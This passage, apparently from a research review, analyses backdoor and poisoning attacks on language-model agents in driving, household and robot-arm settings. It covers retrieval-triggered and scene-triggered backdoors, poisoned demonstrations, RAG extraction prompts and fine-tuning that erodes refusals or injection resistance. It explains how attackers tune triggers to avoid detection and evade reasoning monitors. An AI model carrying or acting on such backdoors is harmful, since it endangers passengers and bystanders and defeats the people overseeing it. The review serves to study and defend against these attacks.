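The 35.5% figure is consistent with the agent retrieving a planted entry in 11 of the test's 31 target scenes and making the harmful decision each time. In the other 20 scenes, it would have retrieved an ordinary case, and the backdoor would have stayed inactive.

GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-7B and PaLM 2 all scored exactly 35.5%. Three models of different sizes from three companies would be unlikely to match so precisely if their own behaviour limited the score. The retriever explains the match, because it was the same in each system and ran before the model received any input. Once it returned a planted entry, all three models responded as they had learned to.

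Both probabilities are rough because they come from so few scenes. A standard 95% confidence interval for the retrieval rate runs from about 21% to 53%. The 100% figure is based on 11 successes out of 11, which would still happen about once in twenty such tests if the true rate were 76%.

The same attack worked far better on HighwayEnv, and Jiao and colleagues attribute the difference to how specific the scenes were. For HighwayEnv they chose a specific model of red car, stopped ahead with its hazard lights on, and hardly anything else in the database could have resembled that. For nuScenes they chose the rubbish bin. The database contained three planted entries and 25 ordinary street scenes, and each description covered the road surface, buildings, trees and other traffic, with perhaps a sentence about the bin. A retriever that compares whole descriptions may well rate a wet street lined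 with shops as closer to another such street than to a dry street with a bin.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two settings also differed in the length and style of their descriptions and in the contents of their databases. A proper test would keep the setting fixed and vary only how unusual the scene was. The effect of database size is also unknown. A driving agent might search 20,000 past scenes rather than 28, and a planted entry about a common scene would then compete with far more entries.

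A rare scene is not always the better choice for an attacker, because the car also has to meet it. Over a long period of driving, the chance of harm in a given scene has three factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{scene occurs}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{scene}) \times P(\text{harmful decision} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

Suppose the red car appears in 10 scenes per million and the bin in 1,000 (both frequencies are invented). At the retrieval rates above, the red car would cause about 10 harmful decisions and the bin about 355. An attacker willing to wait would choose the bin, but one who wants to harm a particular car on a particular day would choose the red car and park it in the road. The attack would almost certainly work, and the builder would be very unlikely to discover the backdoor during testing.

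### The word attack and the 7.5% result

The word attack puts the marker directly into the description of the current scene, so it can't fail at retrieval. It succeeded in 100% of attacked cases with every model on HighwayEnv and nuScenes, and also in VirtualHome. Jiao and colleagues used it to measure how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. When 7.5% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, the attack succeeded nearly every time on LLaMA2-7B and GPT-3.5.

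That percentage is not a safety threshold. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in all of them, although the largest had over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 on different amounts of clean and poisoned data, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share.

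If the same holds for driving models, a fine-tuning set ten times larger would need the same number of poisoned examples, and their share would drop from 7.5% to about 0.75%. This would need testing, since Souly and colleagues trained their backdoors to produce gibberish, switch languages or comply with harmful requests, none of which involves planning a manoeuvre. The number matters more to an outsider who can slip only a few examples into a builder's own fine-tuning set than to BALD's publisher, who controls all the data.

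### Why an attacker who controls the weights would want a database

An attacker who controls the weights needs a trigger to keep the backdoor hidden, but could deliver the trigger by a simpler route than the database. Each extra component adds another possible failure, as the 35.5% shows.

But the trigger has to reach the model at the right moment, and for a moving car that is difficult. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes an attack for which it is easy. There, too, a publisher fine-tunes a backdoored model that a victim connects to a private database, but the trigger arrives in the live query and the attacker leaves the database alone. In symbols, the model's trained response to a query $\tilde{q}$ is

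$$y^{\star} = \begin{cases} y^{b} & \text{if the trigger is not in } \tilde{q} \\ \mathrm{Enc}(R(\tilde{q},K)) & \text{if it is,} \end{cases}$$

where $y^b$ is a normal answer, $R(\tilde{q},K)$ is whatever the system has retrieved from the private database $K$, and $\mathrm{Enc}$ disguises it. The model thus leaks the retrieved text to whoever typed the query. This suits a chatbot that takes questions from strangers. A driving agent writes its own query from what the camera sees, and an outsider who wanted to put a phrase into it would have to break into the system while it was running. Retrieval spares the attacker the break-in. The agent fetches the marker itself, as part of its normal operation, and it does so in the scene that the attacker selected.

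The database also lets the attacker choose the scene after fine-tuning. In the scene attack, the publisher has to decide during fine-tuning which surroundings will activate the backdoor, and can't change them after a builder has installed the model. In the knowledge attack, the weights contain only the response to the marker. The contributor can plant an entry about a red car this month and one about a level crossing the next, and the model will respond to both without further training. The attacker can change only when and where the backdoor activates, because the harmful decision is fixed in the weights.

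These advantages depend on the attacker being able to keep writing to the database. An attacker who could plant only one entry would gain less from them, and one with no database access would have to use the scene attack.

### Small tests, written scenes

Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets were small. They used ten tasks for the household tests and 50 nuScenes scenes to measure normal driving, so each scene counts for two percentage points. With retrieval, the backdoored GPT-3.5 matched the benign version at 66%, and the backdoored LLaMA2-7B scored 80% against the benign version's 74%. The backdoored PaLM 2 scored 72% against 84%, a loss of six scenes. Jiao and colleagues call the loss of normal performance negligible, which is generous for PaLM 2 on nuScenes, although the six-scene difference could be partly chance.

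GPT-4 also supplied the decisions counted as correct for nuScenes. As a check, three people judged ten scenes, and GPT-4 agreed with the majority in about nine. Some of the errors counted against the models may therefore be mistakes in the reference decisions.

A more serious limit is that the models received text descriptions instead of images. The researchers had told GPT-4 that the bin was always there and that it should include the bin in the description even if it couldn't see it. This is a reasonable way to study the model and the retriever, but it removes a step at which the attack could fail. On a real road, the perception program would have to detect the bin and describe it in words similar enough to the planted entry for the retriever to match them. The product of probabilities would then include the probability of this step, which the experiment fixed at 1.

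The effect of the models' age is harder to assess, because no result here establishes how often the attack would work on a current model. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that greater size alone offers little protection against a planted backdoor, at least up to 13 billion parameters. A newer model might also mention the marker in its reasoning, as GPT-3.5 and the others did, and a monitor reading that reasoning could catch it.

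Finally, all the experiments ran on simulators and recorded data. On nuScenes, the researchers scored the model's written decision, and no vehicle carried it out. A production car would probably have an automatic emergency brake that doesn't rely on the language model, but they didn't test whether it would have stopped the car before the bin.

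## Physical scenes as triggers for a fine-tuned model

BALD's scene attack uses the surroundings as the trigger and does not need the database. It depends only on the model's altered weights and a physical scene, which can be as ordinary as a rubbish bin in the road. The camera works correctly, and the attacker needs no access to the running system.

### Why the training data needed near misses

A model can easily recognise an unusual phrase, but there is often no sharp boundary between one physical scene and another. When Jiao and colleagues simply added examples of the target scene with the harmful decision, the backdoored GPT-3.5 made that decision in 94% of target scenes and 96% of "boundary" scenes, which differed from the target in some small element. For example, if the target scene had a bin in the road, a boundary scene might have the bin on the pavement.

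If a car accelerated in all of these scenes, a test drive would soon reveal the problem. The vulnerability also would not be joint, just as it would not be with a trigger as common as a traffic cone. So the attacker has to train the model to distinguish the scenes that count as the trigger from those that don't.

Jiao and colleagues therefore added boundary scenes with sensible decisions to the training data. False alarms fell to 10%, but attack success fell to 18%, so the model had largely stopped misbehaving in any scene. They recovered most of the loss by giving target and boundary scenes different styles of written reasoning, which raised attack success to 78%, with 12% false alarms. A larger share of target scenes relative to boundary scenes made the attack more reliable but also made false alarms more common.

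The table shows the results of the full method, in percentages. The last column is the accuracy of the same model after benign fine-tuning.

| Model and setting | Attack success | False alarms in boundary scenes | Normal accuracy | Benign model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HighwayEnv | 95.1 | 13.1 | 78.0 | 100.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B, HighwayEnv | 74.2 | 22.6 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| PaLM 2, HighwayEnv | 100.0 | 42.0 | 80.6 | 99.2 |
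| GPT-3.5, nuScenes | 78.0 | 12.0 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B, nuScenes | 86.0 | 16.0 | 66.0 | 70.0 |
| PaLM 2, nuScenes | 36.0 | 2.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 |

The study's abstract reports attack success rates "exceeding 65%" and up to 90%. PaLM 2's 36% on nuScenes is below that range, and two of the HighwayEnv results are above it. The six results average 78.2%.

On HighwayEnv, PaLM 2 misbehaved in every target scene, but also in 42% of the scenes that only resembled a target. On nuScenes, it had almost no false alarms but missed most of its targets. Judging how well a scene trigger works therefore requires the false alarm rate as well as the attack success rate.

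The drop in normal accuracy on HighwayEnv is a bigger problem for the attacker. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 78%, and nearly all of the errors put the car in the more dangerous lane. The vulnerability is not strictly joint, because the model does this much harm in ordinary traffic without the trigger. The nuScenes models come closer to being strictly joint, with losses of two to four scenes out of 50.

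In the household version, the trigger was the kitchen, and the robot put a knife on the bed in 85% of attacked trials. Six of the ten standard test tasks involved the kitchen, so Jiao and colleagues had to generate 19 other tasks to measure normal behaviour. A builder who ran the ten standard tasks would have found the backdoor immediately.

### Objects that the model sees for itself

The models in BALD read descriptions of scenes, while *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) planted backdoors in vision-language models that receive the camera image directly. The attacker is again a publisher who releases a fine-tuned model. In the household simulator OmniGibson, the trigger was a kitchen knife, which the attacker wanted the robot to put on the sofa. In EB-ALFRED, also a household simulator, the trigger was a vase, which the attacker wanted the robot to drop on the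 floor.

The intended behaviour is a switch between two policies:

$$\tilde{\pi}(a_t \mid q, h_t, v_t) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{benign}}(a_t \mid q, h_t, v_t) & t < \hat{t} \\ \pi^{\text{attack}}(a_t \mid q, h_t, v_t) & t \ge \hat{t} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the user's instruction, $h_t$ the history of actions and feedback, $v_t$ the current image, and $\hat{t}$ the first step at which the object is visible. After that step, the robot is meant to pursue the attacker's goal even if the object is no longer visible. Successful attacks took nine steps on average, whereas a single wrong decision was enough in BALD's driving tests.

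A knife looks different from every angle and in every light, so the model again needed help to distinguish scenes with the trigger from scenes without it. Zhan and colleagues used pairs of examples with the same home and the same history, one with the object in view and one without. The model learned to prefer the attacker's action when the object was in view and the ordinary action when it was not. The table shows the results, in percentages, of training without and with these pairs.

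| Model and simulator | Attack success, without → with pairs | False triggering, without → with pairs | Normal success with pairs | Benign model's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, OmniGibson | 47.6 → 77.9 | 7.0 → 0.0 | 18.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, EB-ALFRED | 40.2 → 59.2 | 22.5 → 0.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 |
| InternVL3-8B, OmniGibson | 46.5 → 74.1 | 50.0 → 0.0 | 23.0 | 19.0 |
| InternVL3-8B, EB-ALFRED | 69.0 → 80.8 | 81.3 → 0.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 |

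The pairs were more effective here than the boundary scenes were in BALD, since they both raised attack success and removed false alarms. Each false-alarm rate of zero comes from 100 test scenarios, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't support this kind of training with images, so GPT-4o got no pairs, and its attack success was 32.4% and 55.8%.

All the scenarios for normal behaviour were set in homes without the trigger object. This makes the test lenient when the trigger is a kitchen knife, which a household robot would probably encounter within a day. Zhan and colleagues mention rarer conditions, such as two objects appearing together or an apple falling to the ground, but they didn't test them and expect them to be harder to teach.

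The agents also performed poorly, completing only 18% to 34% of ordinary tasks. They reached the attacker's goal roughly two to four times as often. This may be partly because the attacker's goal was always the same, while the ordinary tasks varied. Robots this unreliable would not be commercially viable, and the results don't establish how the attack would work on a competent one.

Unusual locations made little difference. The backdoor activated 92.3% of the time when knives were in bathrooms, gardens, supermarkets, garages and hallways. The model had more difficulty with small or partly hidden vases, and most failures in EB-ALFRED happened because the backdoor didn't activate. OmniGibson made this somewhat easier by drawing labelled boxes around task-relevant objects.

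### Triggers in the robot's body

The condition can also be tactile. *STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) used the pattern of foot contact that arises when a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, walks over a dense patch of small stones or low spikes in a simulated room. A fine-tuned planner received a map, a list of remembered objects and the contact measurements, and chose the next point to walk to. After the trigger, the planner was supposed to steer the robot towards a blue cylinder that represented a person.

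Legged robots often stumble in normal use, and starting, stopping, rubbing along a wall and bumping into furniture all produce odd contact readings. For this reason, almost half of the recorded examples (1,311 of 2,686) were near misses, meaning harmless contact events with harmless decisions. Only 124 were real crossings of the patch.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the planner 240 recorded inputs. It chose to approach the cylinder in 61 of 80 patch crossings (76%), 6 of 80 harmless contact events and 1 of 80 ordinary situations. All 124 crossings from the main collection had gone into training, so the source of the 80 supposedly unseen crossings is unclear. If they overlapped with the training data, the 76% success rate is too high.

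The researchers argue that 76% understates the danger, because a robot crossing the patch queries the planner several times and each query is another chance for the backdoor to activate. But false alarms accumulate in the same way. At 7.5% per harmless contact event, a robot that had 20 such events would walk towards the person at least once with a probability of about 79%, if the events were independent. They probably aren't, but a backdoor with this false alarm rate would be hard to hide for long.

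In some complete simulated runs, the robot turned towards the cylinder. Zhang and colleagues present these runs as demonstrations and give no success rate for them. They leave tests on a real robot to future work.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, chose a quieter signal, the position of a robot arm's six joints before it starts a task. Their attacker doesn't publish a model. He or she contributes altered demonstrations to the data with which a builder fine-tunes a VLA, and later, as a maintenance technician, sets the arm to a slightly unusual starting position. The goal is only that the task should fail. (A technician with that kind of access could also loosen a screw, although an odd starting position would be harder to trace.)

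Guo and colleagues tested five models on five tasks using a real SO-101, a cheap robot arm that hobbyists can print and assemble. They poisoned 10% of the demonstrations. They compared their method with two earlier attacks, TrojanRobot and BadVLA, whose triggers are visible objects, and repeated the comparison in LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks. The table gives the range of attack success rates across models and tasks, excluding LIBERO's long tasks.

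| Attack | Trigger | Real arm (%) | Simulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanRobot | visible object | 36–71 | 80–88 |
| BadVLA | visible object | 54–76 | 83–89 |
| State Backdoor | starting position | 90–98 | 82–90 |

The three attacks worked about equally well in simulation. On the real arm, the visible triggers became much less effective, while the starting-position trigger worked as well as before. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in lighting, viewpoint and background, which alter how an object looks but not the angle of a joint. This explanation is plausible, and it is a good reason to distrust success rates for visual triggers measured only in simulation. However, the experiment didn't vary lighting and viewpoint separately, and researchers who compare their own method with others have some freedom in how well they set up the other methods.

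Failure rate is also a weak measure of the attack's success, because arms fail even when they aren't attacked. In simulation, the models ACT and DP failed about half of LIBERO's long tasks without an attack. With the trigger, their reported failure rates were slightly lower, at 45.7% and 43.2%. Either the trigger had no effect there or failures were counted in some unexplained way. The results also lack a failure rate for a clean model that starts from the altered position, so it's unclear how much of the harm depends on the poisoned weights and how much comes from the arm's awkward starting position.

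### Two poisoned demonstrations per task

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made that missing comparison in simulation and set a harder goal for the attack. When a certain extra object was on the table, the arm had to ignore its instruction, pick up the object and put it where the attacker chose. They poisoned only 1% of the demonstrations.

With OpenVLA-OFT, one of four models, the arm failed its instructed task at the following rates on LIBERO's tasks about spatial relations.

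| Weights | Without the object (%) | With the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Backdoored | 4.8 | 96.2 |

The interaction term is $0.962 - 0.048 - 0.056 + 0.024 = 0.88$, and the three rates other than 96.2% lie within about three points of each other. The 2.4% rate comes from an earlier published evaluation, whose procedure may have differed. The backdoored model carried out the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials, while the clean model never did. Of the attacks in this section, this is the clearest case of a vulnerability that depends on both the weights and the scene.

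Huang and colleagues used access to the model's internals to compute a surface pattern, size and position for the object that would hold the model's attention. With the unmodified object, the attacker's task succeeded in only 20.4% of trials. They also used a special training procedure to protect what the model learned from the few poisoned demonstrations. With the computed object but one shared set of trainable weights, the success rate was 68.8%. An attacker who could only slip demonstrations into somebody else's dataset would not control the training procedure, so the headline rate doesn't apply to them.

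Huang and colleagues then used a real AgileX PiPER arm with one camera. They fine-tuned the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ on four tasks, with 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations for each. The trigger was an extra blue cup, which the attacker wanted the arm to put on a white plate. They ran 20 trials of each task with the cup and 20 without.

The arm reached the attacker's goal in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and failed its instructed task in 72. With 80 trials, the true rate for the attacker's goal could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The observed rate varied from 40% on one task to 70% on another.

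Some of the 72 disrupted trials would have failed without the attack, since the backdoored arm succeeded in only 48 of 80 trials (60%) when the cup was absent. A model with no poisoned data succeeded in 62.5%, so the poisoning barely affected normal use. The 46 trials in which the arm picked up the cup and placed it on a plate are better evidence that the attack worked, because an arm is unlikely to do that by accident. On the most difficult task, which had two stages, the arm did what its user wanted in 30% of trials and what the attacker wanted in 70%.

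*!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) examines an outside attacker who can only contribute data. Hobbyists and laboratories share robot recordings through LeRobot, an open-source platform, with no guarantee that contributors are honest. The researchers fine-tuned smolVLA, a small open model, to pick up a Lego brick with a real SO-101 arm. They added either one or three poisoned recordings to 320 clean ones, making the poisoned recordings from existing ones without any new work on the robot.

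The trigger was a word in the instruction rather than anything in the scene, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily poisoned data gets into the weights than of how physical triggers work. With three poisoned recordings, the trigger word reduced success from about 50% to zero, and the arm locked in a fixed position. With one, success fell to 6.7%. But the word also reduced the unpoisoned model's success rate to 27.8%, so about half of the drop seen with one poisoned recording came from the word alone.

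When Bühler and Schutera wrote their paper, LeRobot's community collection held about 22,900 recordings, so poisoning 1% would take roughly 230. They don't know whether the attack would work at that scale. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, an attacker might need far fewer.

### When nobody can read the plan

All the physical robot arms in this section ran end-to-end models. The driving, household and legged agents ran only in simulators or on recorded scenes, but they produced output a person could read.

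In BALD, the models' reasoning mentioned the physical trigger, as it had with the marker. When the bin appeared, the driving model's reasoning stated that the scene satisfied an invented law and concluded that the car should accelerate. The household robot's program included a comment introducing an additional plan. The agents in BEAT also wrote statements that revealed the attack, and Zhan and colleagues counted false alarms by looking for such statements. An attacker may not be able to train the model to omit them without weakening the attack, because in BALD the distinctive reasoning brought attack success back up from 18% to 78%.

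An inspector can observe only the movements of an end-to-end arm, and these look reasonable for much of an attack. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, every attack they examined stage by stage almost always got the arm to approach the trigger object, including attacks that rarely achieved anything afterwards. An inspector would see an arm reaching for a cup on a table full of objects it might normally reach for. Failures also reveal little when the same arm drops or misses objects in 40% of its tasks without an attack.

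This concealment makes the attack harder to complete. A text planner only has to output the word for "accelerate", and the controller carries out the action. A VLA has to keep following the attacker's task as it approaches, grips, lifts, carries and releases an object, while each movement changes the next image. When Huang and colleagues tested GoBA, an earlier attack, on OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate fell by about 50 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it.

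An attacker who only wants the task to fail can avoid that difficulty. Bühler and Schutera compared the joint positions their model predicted with those in 80 recordings of a person doing the task properly. With one poisoned recording in the training data, the trigger word barely changed the match, which was 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arm still moved roughly as it should, but in 84 of 90 trials the brick didn't end up on its square.

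## How fine-tuning changes the response to untrusted text

The backdoors described so far exist because someone deliberately tampered with the weights. Fine-tuning by an honest developer may also change how easily untrusted text misleads the model, whether the text comes from the retrieval database or from a sign in front of the camera.

Measuring this takes four rates of harm: for the general model and the fine-tuned model, each with and without the malicious text, on the same task. The change in sensitivity is

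$$\Delta = (Y_{\text{tuned, text}} - Y_{\text{tuned, clean}}) - (Y_{\text{general, text}} - Y_{\text{general, clean}}).$$

This is the interaction term for two components, with fine-tuning as the change to the weights. It is negative if fine-tuning made the model less vulnerable to the untrusted text and positive if it made the model more vulnerable. In the earlier example, where a sign fooled a car in 20% of trials before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, $\Delta$ would be 0.40, provided neither model did any harm without the sign. Few experiments report all four rates needed to calculate $\Delta$.

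### Poisoned examples in the prompt

BadChain, an attack published in 2024, works through a model's prompt and does not change its weights. Developers often include a few worked examples in the prompt to show the model how to reason. The attacker alters some of these examples so that a trigger phrase leads to a wrong answer, and the model imitates the pattern when the phrase appears in a new question. A driving agent's retrieved cases serve as worked examples, so a poisoned database could in principle deliver this attack.

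According to Jiao and colleagues, BadChain succeeded more than 85% of the time on average on general reasoning tasks, such as arithmetic, against models without task fine-tuning. When they tried it on driving models with benign fine-tuning, it succeeded in 5.6% to 48.4% of cases. The HighwayEnv error rates in the table, again derived from the published accuracies, are upper limits on how often the model made the choice the attacker wanted.

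| Fine-tuned model | HighwayEnv errors, clean prompt (%) | HighwayEnv errors, poisoned examples but no trigger (%) | HighwayEnv attack success (%) | nuScenes attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 12.9 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.0 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 26.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.8 | 16.1 | 5.6 | 10.0 |

PaLM 2 made fewer dangerous choices with the trigger than it made errors without it, so the backdoor apparently didn't work on that model. But the poisoned examples still raised its error rate in ordinary traffic from 0.8% to 16.1%, which an attack success rate doesn't measure. In the household simulator, the attack succeeded 20% of the time, and the robot's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40% to 17%.

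Jiao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can make models much more robust to this kind of attack. Their comparison can't establish that, because the task changed along with the weights, and BadChain may be less effective on driving than on arithmetic. They didn't test the attack on the same driving task before fine-tuning. The result of that test would need careful interpretation, because the general LLaMA2-7B got only 41.9% of HighwayEnv decisions right without an attack.

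The study contains one comparison on the same task. The researchers inserted the marker phrase from BALD into the input of the general models and the models with benign fine-tuning, and measured how much accuracy changed. On HighwayEnv, the average change across the three models, with and without retrieval, was 2.9 percentage points before fine-tuning and 0.8 afterwards. On nuScenes the averages were 4.0 and 3.3, a difference equivalent to less than one test scene. This is mild evidence that fine-tuning protects the models in one of the two settings. The test is also easy to pass, because the phrase contains no instructions and the researchers chose it to have no effect on a benign model.

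### Asking a model to copy out its documents

An older experiment compares the same models before and after ordinary fine-tuning on medical answers. In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) connected each of three open models to a database of medical literature and sent three published attack prompts that ask the model to repeat whatever it has retrieved. They counted an attack as successful if the model output at least one of the three retrieved documents. The table gives averages over four sets of medical questions.

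| Model | Attack prompt | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | A | 14.3 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | B | 38.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | C | 66.7 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A | 28.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | B | 32.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | C | 76.8 | 59.3 |

The third model, Gemma-2B, hardly ever obeyed, with or without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning helped most against prompt C, which had been the most effective before fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues attribute the protection to specialisation, arguing that answering medical questions does not require a model to follow unrelated instructions. But in nine of the 24 separate comparisons for Llama and Qwen, the attack succeeded more often after fine-tuning. On one question set, prompt B's success rate against Qwen rose from 24% to 56%.

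Fine-tuning evidently changed which wording worked best, and an attacker can try several. If the attacker picks the best of the three prompts for each question set, fine-tuning still lowers the success rate from 67% to 45% against Llama and from 77% to 59% against Qwen. New prompts aimed at the fine-tuned models might have succeeded more often, but the researchers didn't write any.

The same study then reversed the effect by changing the fine-tuning data. The attacker contributed 5% of the examples, each of which paired a trigger word with a copy of the supplied documents. Neither the database nor the retriever was altered, and the attacker had no control over the training procedure. With the trigger, extraction succeeded in 81.6% of cases on Llama, 96.7% on Qwen and 94.1% on Gemma. (Llama's average would be close to 99% without one question set, on which the attack reached only 30.6%.)

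Gemma's result is the most interesting. The model had looked safe only because it did not follow instructions in untrusted text at all, and fine-tuning on a small amount of data made it follow them.

The poisoned data also helped attackers who didn't know the trigger. On one question set, the three ordinary prompts succeeded against Gemma in 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.6% of cases after benign fine-tuning, and in 19.4%, 16.0% and 18.0% after poisoned fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues suspect that the poisoned examples strengthened a general tendency to repeat retrieved text. The leak on Gemma needs both altered weights and a malicious prompt, so it comes close to a joint vulnerability. On Llama, the same prompts worked before any poisoning, so a similar rise would only have amplified an existing weakness.

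### Losing the habit of refusing

Before releasing a general model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests. A robot builder who then fine-tunes the model on a narrow task may undo part of that training.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tested an extreme case by fine-tuning Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then asked it 150 text questions and 250 questions about everyday images, all on unrelated topics. For each question, they sampled three answers, had another model rate how harmful each was from 0 to 100, and kept the most harmful one.

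The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on the image questions and reached 41.2 on the text questions. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and the gap between the image and text scores was largest when that set was smallest. In that version, the image score was 39.1 and the text score was 1.2. A builder who tested it only with text would have seen nothing wrong, even if the model was going to receive images from a camera.

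A further round of fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from another subject lowered the image score from 70.7 to 40.8. Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.1 when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. The smallest LoRA version trained entirely on harmful data has the same score and margin of error, so one of the two results may be a misprint.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training set contains no harmful examples. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes fine-tuning three text models on Dolly, an ordinary collection of questions and answers. Afterwards, each model's average harmfulness on a set of dangerous requests was between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, substantially higher than before. This result is compatible with Peng and colleagues' finding that ordinary fine-tuning made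 their models somewhat harder to exploit, because the two experiments measured different things.

A model's willingness to refuse affects only some attacks through untrusted text. In the Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow a command planted in its data, because the command may look legitimate. A well-trained model might refuse an order to drive at a pedestrian, but it wouldn't refuse an order to take the next left, which could still deliver a passenger or a parcel to the wrong place. Fine-tuning that weakens refusals therefore removes a barrier against the first order but may not affect how the model responds to the second. Gulati and Raval tested neither kind of planted command and didn't use a robot.

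### Text that the robot reads correctly

Signs make legitimacy harder to judge. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used an automated search to write misleading signs for systems built on vision-language models. It tested the signs on agents for emergency drone landing, driving and tracking objects from the air, and on a real robotic vehicle. The paper reports that its attack consistently outperformed earlier ones. Liu and colleagues survey other work in which researchers placed attack text in simulated 3D scenes or printed it on paper for a real robot to read.

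As with the obeyed sign described earlier, the robot reads the text correctly but gives it too much authority, so a sharper camera wouldn't help. Liu and colleagues add that filtering out malicious wording isn't enough either, since even a polite sentence can override the user's instructions when it shouldn't. The robot has to determine both what the text means and what the text is allowed to change.

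A stop sign, for example, governs a car's speed but not its destination. A driver must also obey a handwritten notice that a bridge is closed, but must ignore an advertisement that tells everyone to turn around and visit a furniture shop. Law and custom set the boundary, and the image alone may not show whether the person who put up the notice had any right to.

None of the studies described here showed the same signs to a robot's model before and after task fine-tuning, so the most relevant value of $\Delta$ is unknown. Related evidence supports predictions in both directions. Fine-tuning for driving might make a model less responsive to instructions unrelated to driving, as medical fine-tuning did with some of the extraction prompts. But recordings of people obeying road signs might also strengthen the connection between text in the scene and the next manoeuvre, as the poisoned medical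 examples strengthened the connection between retrieved text and the answer. The fine-tuned model would then be more likely to follow a misleading sign that looked like a road sign.

### What the training examples reward

Developers can also fine-tune a model to resist planted commands. Shi and colleagues collected simulated conversations in which Gemini used a tool, such as an email reader, and the retrieved text contained an instruction to leak private information. They kept attacks that had worked and paired each with a reply that ignored the planted instruction and carried out the user's request. They then retuned three kinds of automated attack against Gemini 2.5, which had received this training, and compared the success rates with those for Gemini 2.0.

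| Attack method | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 (%) | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

Attack success fell by about 47 percentage points on average. It also fell for the calendar tool, which the training data didn't include, although TAP still succeeded nearly every time against that tool. With attack texts written for Gemini 2.0, success fell much further, from 92% to 18%, but this overstates the improvement because a real attacker wouldn't keep using texts written for the old model.

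The two versions of Gemini differed in more than this training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability made it more vulnerable, because models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. Those models are now old, but *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models as software agents over 41,824 attacked runs, also found that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust. If the protection that Peng and colleagues observed arose because fine-tuning made the model worse at following instructions, including planted commands, a system may lose that protection when its builder switches to a better model.

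Training a model to refuse in one form of output may not carry over to another. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, studied models that can answer a question about an image in words or by marking a location. A robot may move towards a marked location before anyone has checked the output. They gave five models the same harmful requests, asking for answers in each form, and all five refused less often when asked for a location. In a test of social bias, one model's written reasoning favoured refusal for 64.5% of requests, yet the model marked a target for over 99%.

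The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture of refusals, harmless requests and ordinary object-location tasks. On a benchmark of directly harmful requests, its rate of refusing to mark a location rose from 9.7% to 96.5%, while its ability to find objects stayed the same. They also trained versions without part of the safety data. The figures below show the percentage of requests each version refused.

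| Safety data in fine-tuning | Direct harm, location | Direct harm, text | Robot safety, location | Harmless requests, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7 | 78.0 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| Text only | 1.8 | 86.5 | 3.0 | 27.3 |
| Locations only | 94.2 | 95.6 | 71.3 | 55.0 |
| Both | 96.5 | 92.9 | 68.9 | 24.7 |

With safety data in text only, the model refused more often in text than before fine-tuning, but less often when asked to mark locations. This version had 20 examples of refusal, against 100 in the locations-only version, but those 20 were enough to change its behaviour in text. A likely reason for the drop in location refusals is that the training mixture still included exercises in locating objects. Every exercise rewarded the model for marking something, and with the location refusals gone, no example showed it refusing to do so. Ordinary robot demonstrations have the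 same bias, since nearly all of them show the robot doing what the input asked.

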